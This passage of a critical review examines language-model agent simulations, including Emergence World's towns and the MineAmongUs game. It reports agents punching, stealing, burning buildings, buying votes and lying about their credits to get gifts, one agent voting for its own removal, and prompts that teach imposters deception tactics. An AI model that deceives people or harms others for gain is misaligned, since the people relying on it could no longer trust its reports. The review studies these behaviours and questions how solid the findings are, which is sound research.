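Park and colleagues call the social behaviour in Smallville "emergent rather than pre-programmed". That is fair for Maria's invitation to Klaus, but it doesn't make the party itself the village's invention. For a custom or institution to count as the agents' own, the experimenters would have to leave several things out of the prompts and the scaffold:

- The content. The 5 to 10% tax rate and the Flying Spaghetti Monster both fail here, because Altera wrote them.
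- Anyone whose assigned role is to promote it. Isabella, the tax influencers and the priests all had this role.
- The machinery that makes it work. A tax isn't the agents' own institution if the scaffold tells them when to pay it.
- A shared goal that already asks for it. "Create an efficient community" doesn't list any jobs, but it does invite agents to divide up the work.

Even then, the model's training data would remain an influence, because a model that has read about churches, mayors and money can reproduce them without help from a prompt. *Project Sid* lists among its limitations that its agents cannot simulate how things like democratic systems or fiat economies emerge from scratch.

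Yang told Mitchell the best anecdote for unscripted behaviour. Altera's chief technology officer visited a daily test run and found torches all over the ground. The team traced them to agents who couldn't find certain villagers and had reported them missing to the mayor. The mayor decided to form a search party and told his son, a recent convert to the pasta religion. The son combined the search with a religious event that a priest was holding, then persuaded others to plant torches so that the lost villagers could find their way home. According to Yang, Altera had told the priest only to spread his religion and the mayor only to run the town.

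Altera wrote the religion and the office of mayor, and the agents combined them in a way nobody had planned. But this happened only once, and Yang says reruns from the same starting point turn out quite differently. The torches would be closer to a custom if agents who had never met the priest kept planting them at later parties.

### Patterns that no single agent contains

A much simpler setting, the naming game, provides better evidence that interaction can produce something new. Two agents from a larger population each choose a name from the same options and are rewarded if they match. They then play again with other partners. No option is better than another, and nobody promotes one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend their earlier finding that populations of language models settle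 on a shared name this way. They define emergence strictly, as population-wide coordination that arises from purely local interactions without a central institution.

They also found a collective bias. Models that showed no preference between names when tested alone still favoured some names over others as a population. A small committed minority could get a population to abandon a name that everyone had adopted, and populations of one Llama model sometimes switched names without such a minority.

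Their critics, Barrie and Törnberg, argue that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome. When asked about the prompt, a model identified a coordination game and predicted that it would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that agreement is trivial because agents keep the last name that worked. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that if every pair kept its first successful name, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree. All the models they questioned also described the game as having one opponent, so the models weren't reproducing a known outcome for a whole population.

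The reply is convincing about agreement, and collective bias is hard to explain as recall. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a model has set aside what it knows. They also wrote the reward for matching into the game, so the agents supplied the choice of name and the way it spreads, but not the wish to agree. The result supports the researchers' general case that populations can behave in ways that tests of single agents would miss, but it doesn't show that a religion would appear in Minecraft without priests.

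### Are these towns good models of society?

Long before language models, researchers simulated societies with many simple agents, and others doubted the method. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences. Critics replied that his model left out causes such as structural racism. A simulation can show that one mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but others might produce it too.

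Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations built on language models and found that validation, which checks whether a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose, was poor. Many studies checked only whether the behaviour seemed believable. They classify Smallville as checked by human judgement and by resemblance to well-known social patterns, and Project Sid as checked only by such resemblance. They argue that language models may worsen the existing problems of agent-based modelling because it is hard to tell why a model gave a particular answer, the same input can produce different outputs, and models often portray social groups as stereotypes.

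Comparing agents with real data can reveal errors in behavior that looks believable. The review describes a simulation of the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike influences later users. The agents reproduced the effect but followed the herd more than people do. Isabella's agreeableness may be the same kind of error.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes an "average persona" problem, in which agents behave too much alike, and argues that researchers should limit their claims accordingly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured behavioural variety found less among agents than in human populations. Smallville's 25 agents, each with its own biography, may therefore show far fewer than 25 distinct patterns of behaviour.

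These criticisms mostly concern whether the towns represent human society. A town that does this badly could still be good evidence about language model agents, but it would need different checks. If the aim is to find out what the agents do, it matters less whether real people would pay Altera's tax than whether the agents would behave the same way if the prompt were worded differently. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks of this kind. For Project Sid, researchers could change the influencers' preferred tax rate to 12% and check whether the law changes to match, or remove the instruction to keep the same subgoal and check whether the farmers keep farming.

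### Later towns

Researchers have since reused Smallville for new experiments. *Infected Smallville* (2025) keeps the 25 residents and the party and studies how the threat of disease changes where they go and whom they talk to. The study also changes how residents decide whether to start a conversation, so its results can't be compared directly with the original figures for the spread of news. Reusing a familiar village and event still makes it easier to change one condition and look for a difference, which the first study didn't attempt.

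Other simulations are much larger. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes AgentSociety, which has more than 10,000 agents, and the 2026 survey covers societies of up to a million. Adding agents produces smoother curves, but it doesn't remove an idea planted in the prompts, and a million agents running on one model may share the same tendencies. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) examines how emotions spread through a simulated crowd.

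Smallville and Project Sid largely used one model per town, which makes it hard to separate that model's tendencies from the effects of the agents living together. Park and colleagues suggested that future work should vary the model. *Emergence World* (2026) does so by comparing towns whose agents all use the same model with towns that mix several models.

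## One town run on different models: Emergence World

In spring 2026, Emergence AI, a New York company that builds autonomous agents for businesses, compared models for *Emergence World* by running five versions of one simulated town. Each version had ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four versions used a single model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. The runs were due to last 15 days, but all the agents in the Grok town were dead after about four. The Claude town finished with all ten agents alive and no recorded crime.

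### Energy, credits and votes

The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and agents can read live news and search the internet. On each turn, the scaffold gives the model a prompt containing the agent's role, memories, relationships, surroundings and needs. The model can act only by calling tools, and it has more than 120 of them. Some work only in one place, so an agent has to walk to the library to do research.

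Each agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and the prompt includes a warning in capitals that the agent will die if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, the agent must go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. It starts with three credits and can earn more in periodic grant rounds, where agents present recent work and the others vote on who deserves the money. It can also receive credits as a gift or steal them. An agent that runs out of credits and can't get more will therefore die. Agents can otherwise die only if the residents vote to remove them.

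A proposal at the town hall passes when 70% of the agents support it. The proposer counts as one supporter, so in a town of ten the proposal needs six more. An administrator, a language model invisible to the residents, then carries out the decision. The administrator can amend the town's constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent.

### What happened in each town

The crime totals come from the company's announcement of *Emergence World*, and some of the figures on proposals come from Gizmodo. A crime here means a successful punch, theft or arson.

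| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, 27% rejected |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | A few proposals, mostly popular |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | Two proposals, no votes |

The paper gives a total of 237 for the mixed town and the announcement gives 352, with no explanation for the difference. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to one resident, Flora, in a table, but 56 in a narrative of the same run. The mixed town's figures are therefore best treated as approximate.

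The Grok town had about the same daily crime rate as the Gemini town, though it has the worst reputation of the five. The Gemini town's ten agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and the Grok town's ten committed 183 in four, which both work out to about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. (The Grok figure is a little higher if some agents died before the fourth day.) All the Gemini agents survived, so that much crime doesn't by itself wipe out a town. In this simulation, a punch can't directly kill an agent. Theft can leave the victim unable to recharge, but the thief can use the stolen credits to recharge. The Grok agents may have just been bad at staying alive. One of them, Mira, announced that it was dying and needed one more credit when it already had about 15, and it never recharged.

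The GPT-5-mini agents also failed to do what they needed to survive. They committed only two crimes, almost as few as the agents in Claude's town, but they took so few actions that those crimes made up 0.4% of the total, the same rate as for the Grok agents in the mixed town.

The Claude town's 98% approval rate also covers only the agents who voted. A proposal there passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes in all. About three agents usually didn't vote, and nobody knows how they would have voted. Still, only about seven of the 332 votes were against, even though the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. Emergence AI itself calls this a rubber stamp.

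High turnout isn't much evidence of public spirit either, because participation is a duty under the starting constitution. Some of the laws also came from the prompts. On the first day Flora, the town's resource strategist, proposed a tax on inactive agents. Taxes appear in Flora's role description, along with the statement that the economy "should punish inaction and reward impact".

### Forbidden tools with reasons to use them

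An agent can punch, steal or commit arson with one call to a ready-made tool. The tool descriptions more or less forbid these acts. Assault "is illegal", and theft is "a criminal act" that the victim and any bystanders will notice. But the software does nothing to stop an agent from calling the tools. The researchers say they included them to create moral dilemmas.

The prompt also gives agents reasons to break the rules. One of an agent's needs is Influence, which it can restore by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The next sentence makes physical violence a crime. A punch only requires someone nearby, whereas a blog post has to satisfy another invisible language model, which checks its length and quality and whether it has a picture. The researchers quote this passage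 when describing the town's prohibitions, but they leave out the list in brackets.

Stealing can keep an agent alive, since one theft takes up to ten credits, more than three times what each agent starts with. Arson empties a building for four hours and earns nothing, so scarcity doesn't easily explain the fires. But the tool's description allows arson under one condition: "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model can meet that condition by writing an angry character.

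In the Grok town, the role descriptions also seeded much of the agents' behaviour, including some of their vocabulary. Fighting began within hours, when Blackbox punched Anchor. The description of Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, includes "Take what you can". Anchor was the conflict mediator, but its description includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", lists physical confrontations among its methods and describes complacency as the enemy. Anchor hit back with a line about punching the complacency out. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor over tax evasion and then robbed it.

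But the Claude agents had the same roles, needs and tools, and none of them punched anyone. The prompt can't explain that difference. It gave the agents conflicting cues, and the models resolved them differently. Claude treated "illegal" as a decisive reason not to do something, while Gemini and Grok often treated it as part of the setting, as a player in a crime game might.

Emergence AI did not do a further run with punching removed from the ways to restore Influence, which would show how much violence remained. The prompts also differed slightly between towns because each names the model that powers the agent's "brain", so Emergence AI is only nearly right to describe the model as the one thing that varied. Some of the Grok agents' behaviour could in principle come from descriptions of Grok in its training data.

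### Auditing the lies

Punches are easy to count because each one leaves a tool call in the log, but a lie doesn't leave one. The researchers therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns in batches of 50 and flag possible violations. They then compared each deception flag with the town's records, mainly the ledger of credits and the logs of votes and actions.

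| Town | Confirmed | Impossible to check | Wrong | All deception flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 from declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Grok | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The town without crime had the most confirmed deception. In all 18 cases, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one, when the ledger showed that it had credits left. The prompt displays an agent's balance, so the model normally had the correct figure. These cases fit the usual meaning of deception well, because the speaker stood to gain credits from a false belief.

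The flags are weaker evidence that Claude is the most dishonest of the four models. A claim sent to five neighbours counts as five flags, and the researchers estimate that the 29 Claude flags came from about six episodes. Two of those were the declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to test how the town would respond, so the 18 poverty claims probably came from about four. The Claude town also had ten living agents for the full 15 days. The Grok town produced four confirmed cases in about four days, nearly the Claude town's daily rate.

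It isn't clear that the agents broke any rule by lying. The researchers say they explicitly prohibited deception and hoarding, but neither prohibition appears in the five constitutional articles or the prompt text they published. Elsewhere, they describe deception as a "soft" violation that breaks no explicit rule. The classifier found no hoarding in any town, but the researchers concede that it couldn't reliably detect hoarding from one batch of actions.

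The records can confirm that a statement was false, but they can't always show that the agent had anything to gain from it. In the mixed town, Genome announced "1 CC sent" two seconds after a transfer had failed for lack of funds. That counts as confirmed deception, though it looks more like the Mindcraft character that says "On my way!" and stands still. The case of the Grok agent with 15 unspent credits counts too, although that agent never recharged and so had little use for another credit.

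The researchers list one agent's claim about Lux v1.07, a nonexistent agent, as confirmed misinformation in the mixed town. Elsewhere they explain that residents had proposed creating Lux and that the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent days preparing a welcome. The agent may have been repeating what the town's administrator had told everyone, depending on when it made the claim.

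The audit removed most of the classifier's flags in two towns, leaving 12 of 28 in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. The classifier had flagged agents for fabrication when they truthfully reported thefts and fires, and had labelled honest offers to pay for votes as lies. Other flags concerned boasts such as "I rewrote the ledger", an action that no tool allows and that the records can't confirm or refute. The classifier also overcounted crimes because it included failed attempts and agents' later mentions of what they had done. Across all categories, it flagged 414 violations in the Grok town, where agents completed 183 crimes, and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town, where they completed two.

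The audit could only remove false alarms, not add lies that the classifier had missed. The classifier received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and it may have flagged too few lies in the Gemini town because it is also a Gemini model. The confirmed counts are therefore minimums for false statements, even if some of them overstate deception.

Vote-buying shows a similar gap between talk and action. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes to harm or pressure a third party. Across all five towns, the researchers confirmed two purchased votes and no completed bribes. Even that count is generous, because they define a purchase as an explicit offer, a transfer of credits and a vote in return. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome swapped votes, but no credits moved. In the mixed town, the recipient sent the money back and said that "the Signal is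 not for sale". Someone who read only the conversations would have thought the Grok town much more corrupt than its completed deals show.

### Does behaviour follow the model?

Emergence AI argues that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role. Its best example is Kade, the risk researcher. Violations made up 3.6% of Kade's actions in the Grok town and 0% in the Claude town. The mixed town is a harder test of the claim because agents on the same model can be compared with each other.

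| Agent in the mixed town | Role | Model | Violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | Explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
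| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. Both ran on Gemini, which fits the claim, but Anchor also ran on Gemini and committed only three. Anchor took fewer actions than the other two, but Flora's rate per action was still 13 times Anchor's. Anchor was also the agent instructed to seek physical confrontations, so the role descriptions don't predict the pattern any better than the model does. Horizon, which ran on GPT-5-mini, broke the rules at more than three times Anchor's rate.

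The mixed town had two or three agents per model, each in a different role, so we can't tell whether an agent's behaviour came from its model, its role or chance. An early quarrel could have led Flora to violence, and everything she did afterwards would count towards Gemini's total. Researchers could rerun the town with the models rotated through the roles. If Flora and Lovely were both violent when run on Gemini, and neither was when run on Claude, the evidence that the model was responsible would be much stronger.

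The evidence about lying is also mixed. The researchers report that 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town came from Gemini agents and none from Claude agents. They also report three confirmed deceptions by Grok agents, which would make the total 13. They conclude that deception, like crime, depends on the model. But Claude agents produced the most confirmed deception when they lived only with each other. The two Claude agents in the mixed town may have been too few for any deception to occur, since the ten who lived together produced only about four episodes.

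The towns still differed far more than we would expect if the model had no effect. Claude's record is the most consistent. Its ten agents in one town committed no crimes, and its two agents in the other committed three violations in 8,168 actions. The generalisation that Gemini agents are violent is much less reliable, given Anchor.

### Good and bad neighbours

The boldest claim in *Emergence World* is that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The researchers attribute this to restraint by a "low-violation majority". A few paragraphs later, they praise the two Claude agents for doing research despite living among a "high-violation majority", by which they mean the same neighbours. Either description is possible because most agents in the mixed town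 committed few violations, while two committed a great many.

The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the Grok town's rate, they would have committed about 105. But the Grok town's figure comes from ten agents over about four days, and the mixed town's comes from three agents in a 15-day run. If Grok agents commit violations most often in the first few days, a longer run would lower their average rate even if the other agents had no influence on them.

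The classifier's daily totals allow a rough check. Over the first four calendar dates, it flagged 315 violations in the Grok town, so three agents' share would be about 95. Over the same dates, it flagged 47 in the mixed town, from all ten agents. Even if the three Grok agents had committed all 47, that would be about half the expected number, so the difference in run length doesn't account for the drop.

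The number of Grok agents might explain the difference between the two towns. Violence in the Grok town came in chains: one agent threw a punch, the victim hit back and a third agent joined in with a theft. An agent that mostly retaliates will do a lot of damage among nine others like it and very little among neighbours who never start a fight. This would be a real effect of the population, but it doesn't require shared norms. The three Grok agents in the mixed town also had only three of the ten roles, and neither Anchor's nor Flora's was among them. And the paper's configuration tables list the "non-reasoning" version of Grok 4.1 Fast for the Grok town but just "grok-4-1-fast" for the mixed town. If those were different versions, the Grok agents in the two towns differed in their model as well as their neighbours.

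Emergence AI has published the logs, so anyone could compare Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in both towns over the same few days. A new experiment could put one Grok agent among nine Claude agents, then two, then five, and repeat each mixture several times.

The company also reports influence in the other direction. In its *Emergence World* announcement, it says that Claude agents, peaceful in a town of their own, took up intimidation and theft when they shared a town with other models' agents, and it suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms. Kade was responsible for all the intimidation and theft, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, did neither. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice.

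Kade's record is too short to show a change. At its rate in the mixed town, Kade would have had about a one-in-four chance of committing no violations in the 1,826 actions it took in the Claude town. The other nine agents there also had clean records, so the difference is probably real, but it needn't involve learning. Kade may have been equally disposed to retaliate in both towns but had reason to only in the mixed town, since nobody in the Claude town burned down its home.

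By the time crime in the mixed town levelled off, seven residents had died, according to the announcement. Their deaths are a simpler explanation than restraint among the residents, which the researchers raise as a possibility.

### One run per town

The researchers acknowledge that all the detailed figures come from one representative run per town, and they say they make no statistical claims about which model is best and no causal claims about the models. They used the cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and they warn that the companies' flagship models might behave differently. They also acknowledge that counts of votes and punches are imperfect measures of governance and crime.

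The researchers respond to the worry about single runs by saying that they ran every configuration several times. The numbers varied, but each town behaved in broadly the same way each time. If the Grok town died out in every run and the Claude town never did, luck is a poor explanation for the difference. This consistency is probably the study's best evidence that the model matters. However, the researchers don't say how many runs there were, and they released logs only for the representative ones. They also assigned the broad labels themselves, such as "collapse" and "shared hallucination with sustained conflict".

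Broad agreement can't support the finer claims either. It doesn't show that Flora is always an arsonist, that Grok agents always calm down in mixed company or that Claude agents always tell the most lies about money. It also doesn't support the announcement's suggestion that creative agents may be prone to instability, which rests on the Gemini town being both the most inventive and the most violent. But the Claude agents published almost as many blog and billboard posts as the Gemini agents (249 to 281) and committed no crimes.

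### The headlines and the second season

Press accounts mostly reported the totals correctly but left out the caveats. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gave the crime figures without mentioning that they came from single runs of low-cost models. He also counted all 332 of the Claude town's votes as votes in favour. Euronews (2026) said the mixed town used three models. Riethmüller, in *Research simulation* on the German technology site heise, wrote that the models could build libraries and town halls, but these were there from the start.

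Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* makes a more misleading error about the cause of the crime. It attributes to the researchers the idea that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation may fit Flora, whose arson increased over many days, but the Grok agents were fighting within hours. The headline's phrase "to survive" fits at most some of the thefts.

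The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. One entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), classes the virtual fires and assaults as harm that had actually occurred. Another, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), credits both Claude and Gemini with keeping order, although the Gemini town had more crime than the other four combined. Anyone who counts entries in such a database to estimate how often AI causes harm would be including simulated assaults that hurt nobody.

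"Self-deletion" refers to Mira, which, according to the announcement, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict repeated the company's description of this as the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself. The paper doesn't describe the episode, so there is no published account of what Mira's prompt contained then or whether anything similar happened in other runs. The town hall had a procedure for removing agents, and the prompt encouraged residents to record their deepest convictions. A model writing a character in those circumstances could write a noble exit without any wish to stop existing.

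A second season began on 29 June 2026. In an interview with Journal du Net, *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), the company's chief executive said that the characters and roles were unchanged, but that Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models had been added to the original four. The season also includes unexpected shocks, which the company calls black swan events. Emergence AI doesn't appear to have published results from it by early December 2026, and no outside group seems to have reanalysed the logs from the first season. Keeping the same ten roles will make the new towns easier to compare with the old ones, but it also keeps Anchor's instructions to manufacture conflict.

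## Deception under assigned roles: Among Us in Minecraft

Nobody told the Claude agents in Emergence World to lie about their credits, whereas lying is built into the rules of the party game *Among Us*. A few players, called imposters, are secretly killers. The rest, called crewmates, try to finish their work and identify the imposters. In August 2026, Ahn and colleagues published MineAmongUs, a Minecraft version of the game, along with a scaffold whose parts they could swap.

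### Two imposters among eight players

Each game has two imposters and six crewmates, and alternates between a task phase and a meeting phase. Nobody can chat in the task phase. Each crewmate has three missions, which they complete by walking to stations around the map and waiting there. Imposters can kill crewmates with a sword but must wait three minutes between kills. When someone reports a body or presses the emergency button, the game moves all living players to a central room. Each player may speak up to three times, and then they vote on whom to eject.

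The crewmates win if they complete all 18 missions or vote out both imposters. Killing a crewmate doesn't cancel the victim's missions, because dead crewmates keep working on them as ghosts. The imposters win once the living crewmates no longer outnumber them, or if the game reaches 200 steps.

Ahn and colleagues chose the team sizes to make the game close. In trials with GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, two imposters won all five games against four crewmates, four of five against five crewmates, and two of five against six. An imposter win rate near 50% therefore reflects the game's design and doesn't measure how cunning the model is.

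### A scaffold with five switches

The scaffold, called ARIA, has five parts, each with two settings.

| Part | Settings |
|---|---|
| View of the game | Only the players in sight, or a full map with everyone's last known position |
| Memory | A list of recent steps, or suspicion scores and notes on each player that a language model updates |
| Planning | One step at a time, or guided by a longer-term strategy that the model revises every five steps |
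| Reflection | None, or a review after each meeting that stores lessons for later |
| Prompt style | Rules and role only, or deception tactics with worked examples |

At each step, the planning part has the model choose a mode, such as killing, reporting a body, exploring or working on a mission (which an imposter can only fake). Another part turns the choice into Mineflayer code.

The imposters' view of the game mattered most. Imposters with only first-person vision never killed anyone, so Ahn and colleagues gave both sides the full map in all later experiments. They also tested two intermediate versions with GPT-4.1-mini, for five games each. Imposters given images and the last known positions of players who had come within 36 blocks made two kills per game but won no games. With the full map but no images, they made 0.2 kills per game and won none. With both the full map and images, they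 made three kills per game and won two of five games. The later results therefore all describe imposters that had more information than a first-person view provides.

### Twenty-three kinds of deceptive act

To go beyond win rates, two of the researchers independently labelled 48 game logs and merged their labels into 23 kinds of deceptive act. Eleven are physical, such as faking a mission, following a victim, checking for witnesses before a kill and leaving a body unreported. The other twelve are verbal, such as inventing an alibi, accusing an innocent player and using a player's own words against them.

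A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled the games for the main analysis. Ahn and colleagues measured its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On games played by GPT-4.1-mini, kappa was 0.709 between Qwen's labels and the human labels, and 0.792 between the two humans. On two games played by Qwen itself, the values were 0.623 and 0.827. Qwen's labels may be less accurate for some players than for others, though they don't seem biased towards its own model. A student who didn't know the labelling scheme also labelled five games, and eight of the 23 kinds exactly matched one of the student's own categories.

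A bigger problem is that the scaffold writes some of the evidence. It attaches a private note to many of an imposter's actions, and the judge reads these notes. The notes for killing, fleeing and wandering are fixed templates, including one about stalking a named player to set up a kill. The scaffold also runs a witness check before each kill. It turns the character around, asks the model whether anyone is watching, turns the character back and asks whether the target is in view. When the judge labels a "witness-aware kill", the model has only answered questions about two pictures, so the caution comes largely from the scaffold. Meeting speeches are better evidence about the model because the model writes them, apart from a stock message for technical failures.

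### Changing only the opponents' scaffold

With the full map fixed, the imposters' other four parts can combine in 16 ways. Ahn and colleagues ran each combination three times for every pairing of two crewmate types and two models, for a total of 192 games. The same model played both sides in each game. This design, called a factorial ablation, is efficient because every game provides evidence about every part.

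| Model | Crewmates' memory and planning | Imposter wins | Crewmate wins by missions | Crewmate wins by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Suspicion scores, one step at a time | 29 of 48 (60%) | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Recent steps, longer-term strategy | 12 of 48 (25%) | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Suspicion scores, one step at a time | 21 of 48 (44%) | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Recent steps, longer-term strategy | 25 of 48 (52%) | 18 | 5 |

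The imposters were the same in both rows for each model, so any difference within a pair of rows comes from the crewmates' scaffold or from chance. To see how much chance could explain, suppose that the crewmates' scaffold made no difference with GPT-4.1-mini. The best estimate of the imposters' win rate would then be 41 out of 96, or 0.427, and the gap between two sets of 48 games would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of

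√(0.427 × 0.573 × (1/48 + 1/48)) ≈ 0.101

The observed gap is 0.604 − 0.250 = 0.354, or about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly once in 2,000 tries. For Qwen3.6-27B, the gap is 0.083 with a standard error of 0.102, or about 0.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

The crewmates' scaffold therefore had a large effect on how often GPT-4.1-mini's imposters won and no clear effect on Qwen's. The two changes differ by about three standard errors, so the scaffold's effect probably depended on the model. The two models never played each other here, so it isn't safe to conclude that either is the more dangerous deceiver. A test with only the first type of crewmate might have pointed to GPT-4.1-mini, and one with only the second to Qwen. Ahn and colleagues also changed the crewmates' memory and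 planning together, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

Changes to the imposters' own scaffold had smaller effects. Imposters with a longer-term strategy won 48 of 96 games, and those without one won 39. The figures for reflection were the same. For both memory and prompt style, imposters won 47 games with the better setting and 40 with the worse one. Ahn and colleagues call the effects of planning and reflection marginally significant because they used a lenient 10% threshold and tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. None of the four effects is significant at the usual 5% level.

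The parts may still matter. With 96 games per setting, the standard error of a difference is about seven percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a real effect of ten points. In repeats with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, the differences for planning and reflection were again in the predicted direction, but each was only one game in 48.

### Lying with and without lessons

In one of the two prompt styles, the meeting prompt describes the imposter as "a skilled liar" and lists six tactics, including giving a specific alibi, such as doing the wiring in the cafeteria, instead of a vague denial, and picking one player to build a case against. The other style gives the game's rules and the agent's role, and adds, "You must not be discovered."

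Teaching imposters tactics made no consistent difference to how often they won. In the 192 games, imposters won 40 of 96 with the tactics and 47 of 96 without them. With Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, they won more often with the tactics. Across all four models, imposters won about 87 of 192 games with the tactics and 84 of 192 without, so the models could evidently play the role without being taught them.

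Ahn and colleagues attribute any deception under the plainer prompt to the model's own reasoning. This is more convincing for speech than for action, because the plainer setting changes the prompts for meetings, votes and movement, but the planning prompt contains advice on deception in either setting. It describes fake missions as "a core blending tactic" and includes a list of mission locations for imposters to use. Another prompt, used when an imposter finds a body, includes the advice that reporting your own kill can deflect suspicion. Fake missions, which the scaffold recommended every time, were the most common deceptive act, accounting for 2,194 of the 11,183 that the judge labelled.

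In meetings, the plainer prompt doesn't suggest any particular lie, so if an imposter falsely claims to have been in the engine room, the model has made up the alibi. But the prompt requires a statement at every turn, so an imposter can't avoid lying by keeping quiet.

### Twelve models play each other

Ahn and colleagues then ran a round-robin in which each of 12 models played the imposters against every model, including itself, as the crewmates. They ran each matchup twice with each of four scaffold combinations, for 12 × 12 × 4 × 2 = 1,152 games.

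Gemini 3 Flash won 70.8% of its 96 games as the imposters, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 65.6%. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B tied for last at 36.5%. The standard error of each win rate is about five percentage points, so the top three are too close to rank. The gap between top and bottom is too large to be luck. The models tested included none of the strongest of late 2026.

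The ranking also changed with the scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash won 83% of its games in two of the four combinations but 67% and 50% in the others. GPT-4.1-mini won 67% in the combination where Gemini 3 Flash won 50%. Each of these figures comes from only 24 games, so some of the variation is chance.

Models that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. To do well in either role, a model has to find its way around, finish tasks and follow a discussion. The win rate therefore seems to largely measure general ability at this game, of which skill at deceiving is only one part.

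The judge's labels suggest different styles of deception among the six models that Ahn and colleagues analysed in detail, the three best and three worst imposters. Camouflage, mostly fake missions, made up 38 to 40% of the deceptive acts by the two leading Gemini models. Kimi K2.5 used less camouflage and relied more on false statements, which were 43% of its deceptive acts. False statements also made up about 43% of Qwen3.5-9B's deceptive acts, but that model came joint last, so a high share of false statements evidently doesn't make a model an effective imposter.

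### Deception or good play

Ahn and colleagues warn that some of what they label as deception may just be competent play, and they ask readers to treat their results as "game-bounded behavioral deception". The warning applies to their main finding, that physical deception is more closely associated with winning than verbal deception. The act most strongly correlated with an imposter win in the 192 games was the witness-aware kill (0.43). The judge found 618 of these, or 3.2 per game, which is close to the number of kills per game in the earlier trials. The scaffold checks for witnesses before every kill, so the judge probably gave nearly every kill this label. Imposters win mainly by killing crewmates, so the correlation would exist even if concealment did not help them.

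The crewmates' wins have the same problem. Of their 105 wins, 98 came from completing the missions and only seven from voting out both imposters. With GPT-4.1-mini, they never won by voting. Its imposters' win rate fell from 60% to 25% because the crewmates completed their missions in time more often, with no sign that they had become better at spotting lies.

Ahn and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on records of games that crewmates had won. Against imposters running the untrained model, crewmates running the trained one won 9 of 16 games, up from 4 of 16 before training. The model had learned to complete its missions, but it voted out fewer imposters than before, 8 of 32 compared with 14 of 32.

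More careful imposters can also win less often. GPT-5-mini won 14 of 24 games at its original reasoning setting and 5 of 24 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. At the higher setting, it repeatedly planned to delay a kill until there were no witnesses, and the crewmates used the time to finish their missions. Judged by win rate alone, it would seem a worse deceiver with more reasoning effort, although it took more care to avoid being seen.

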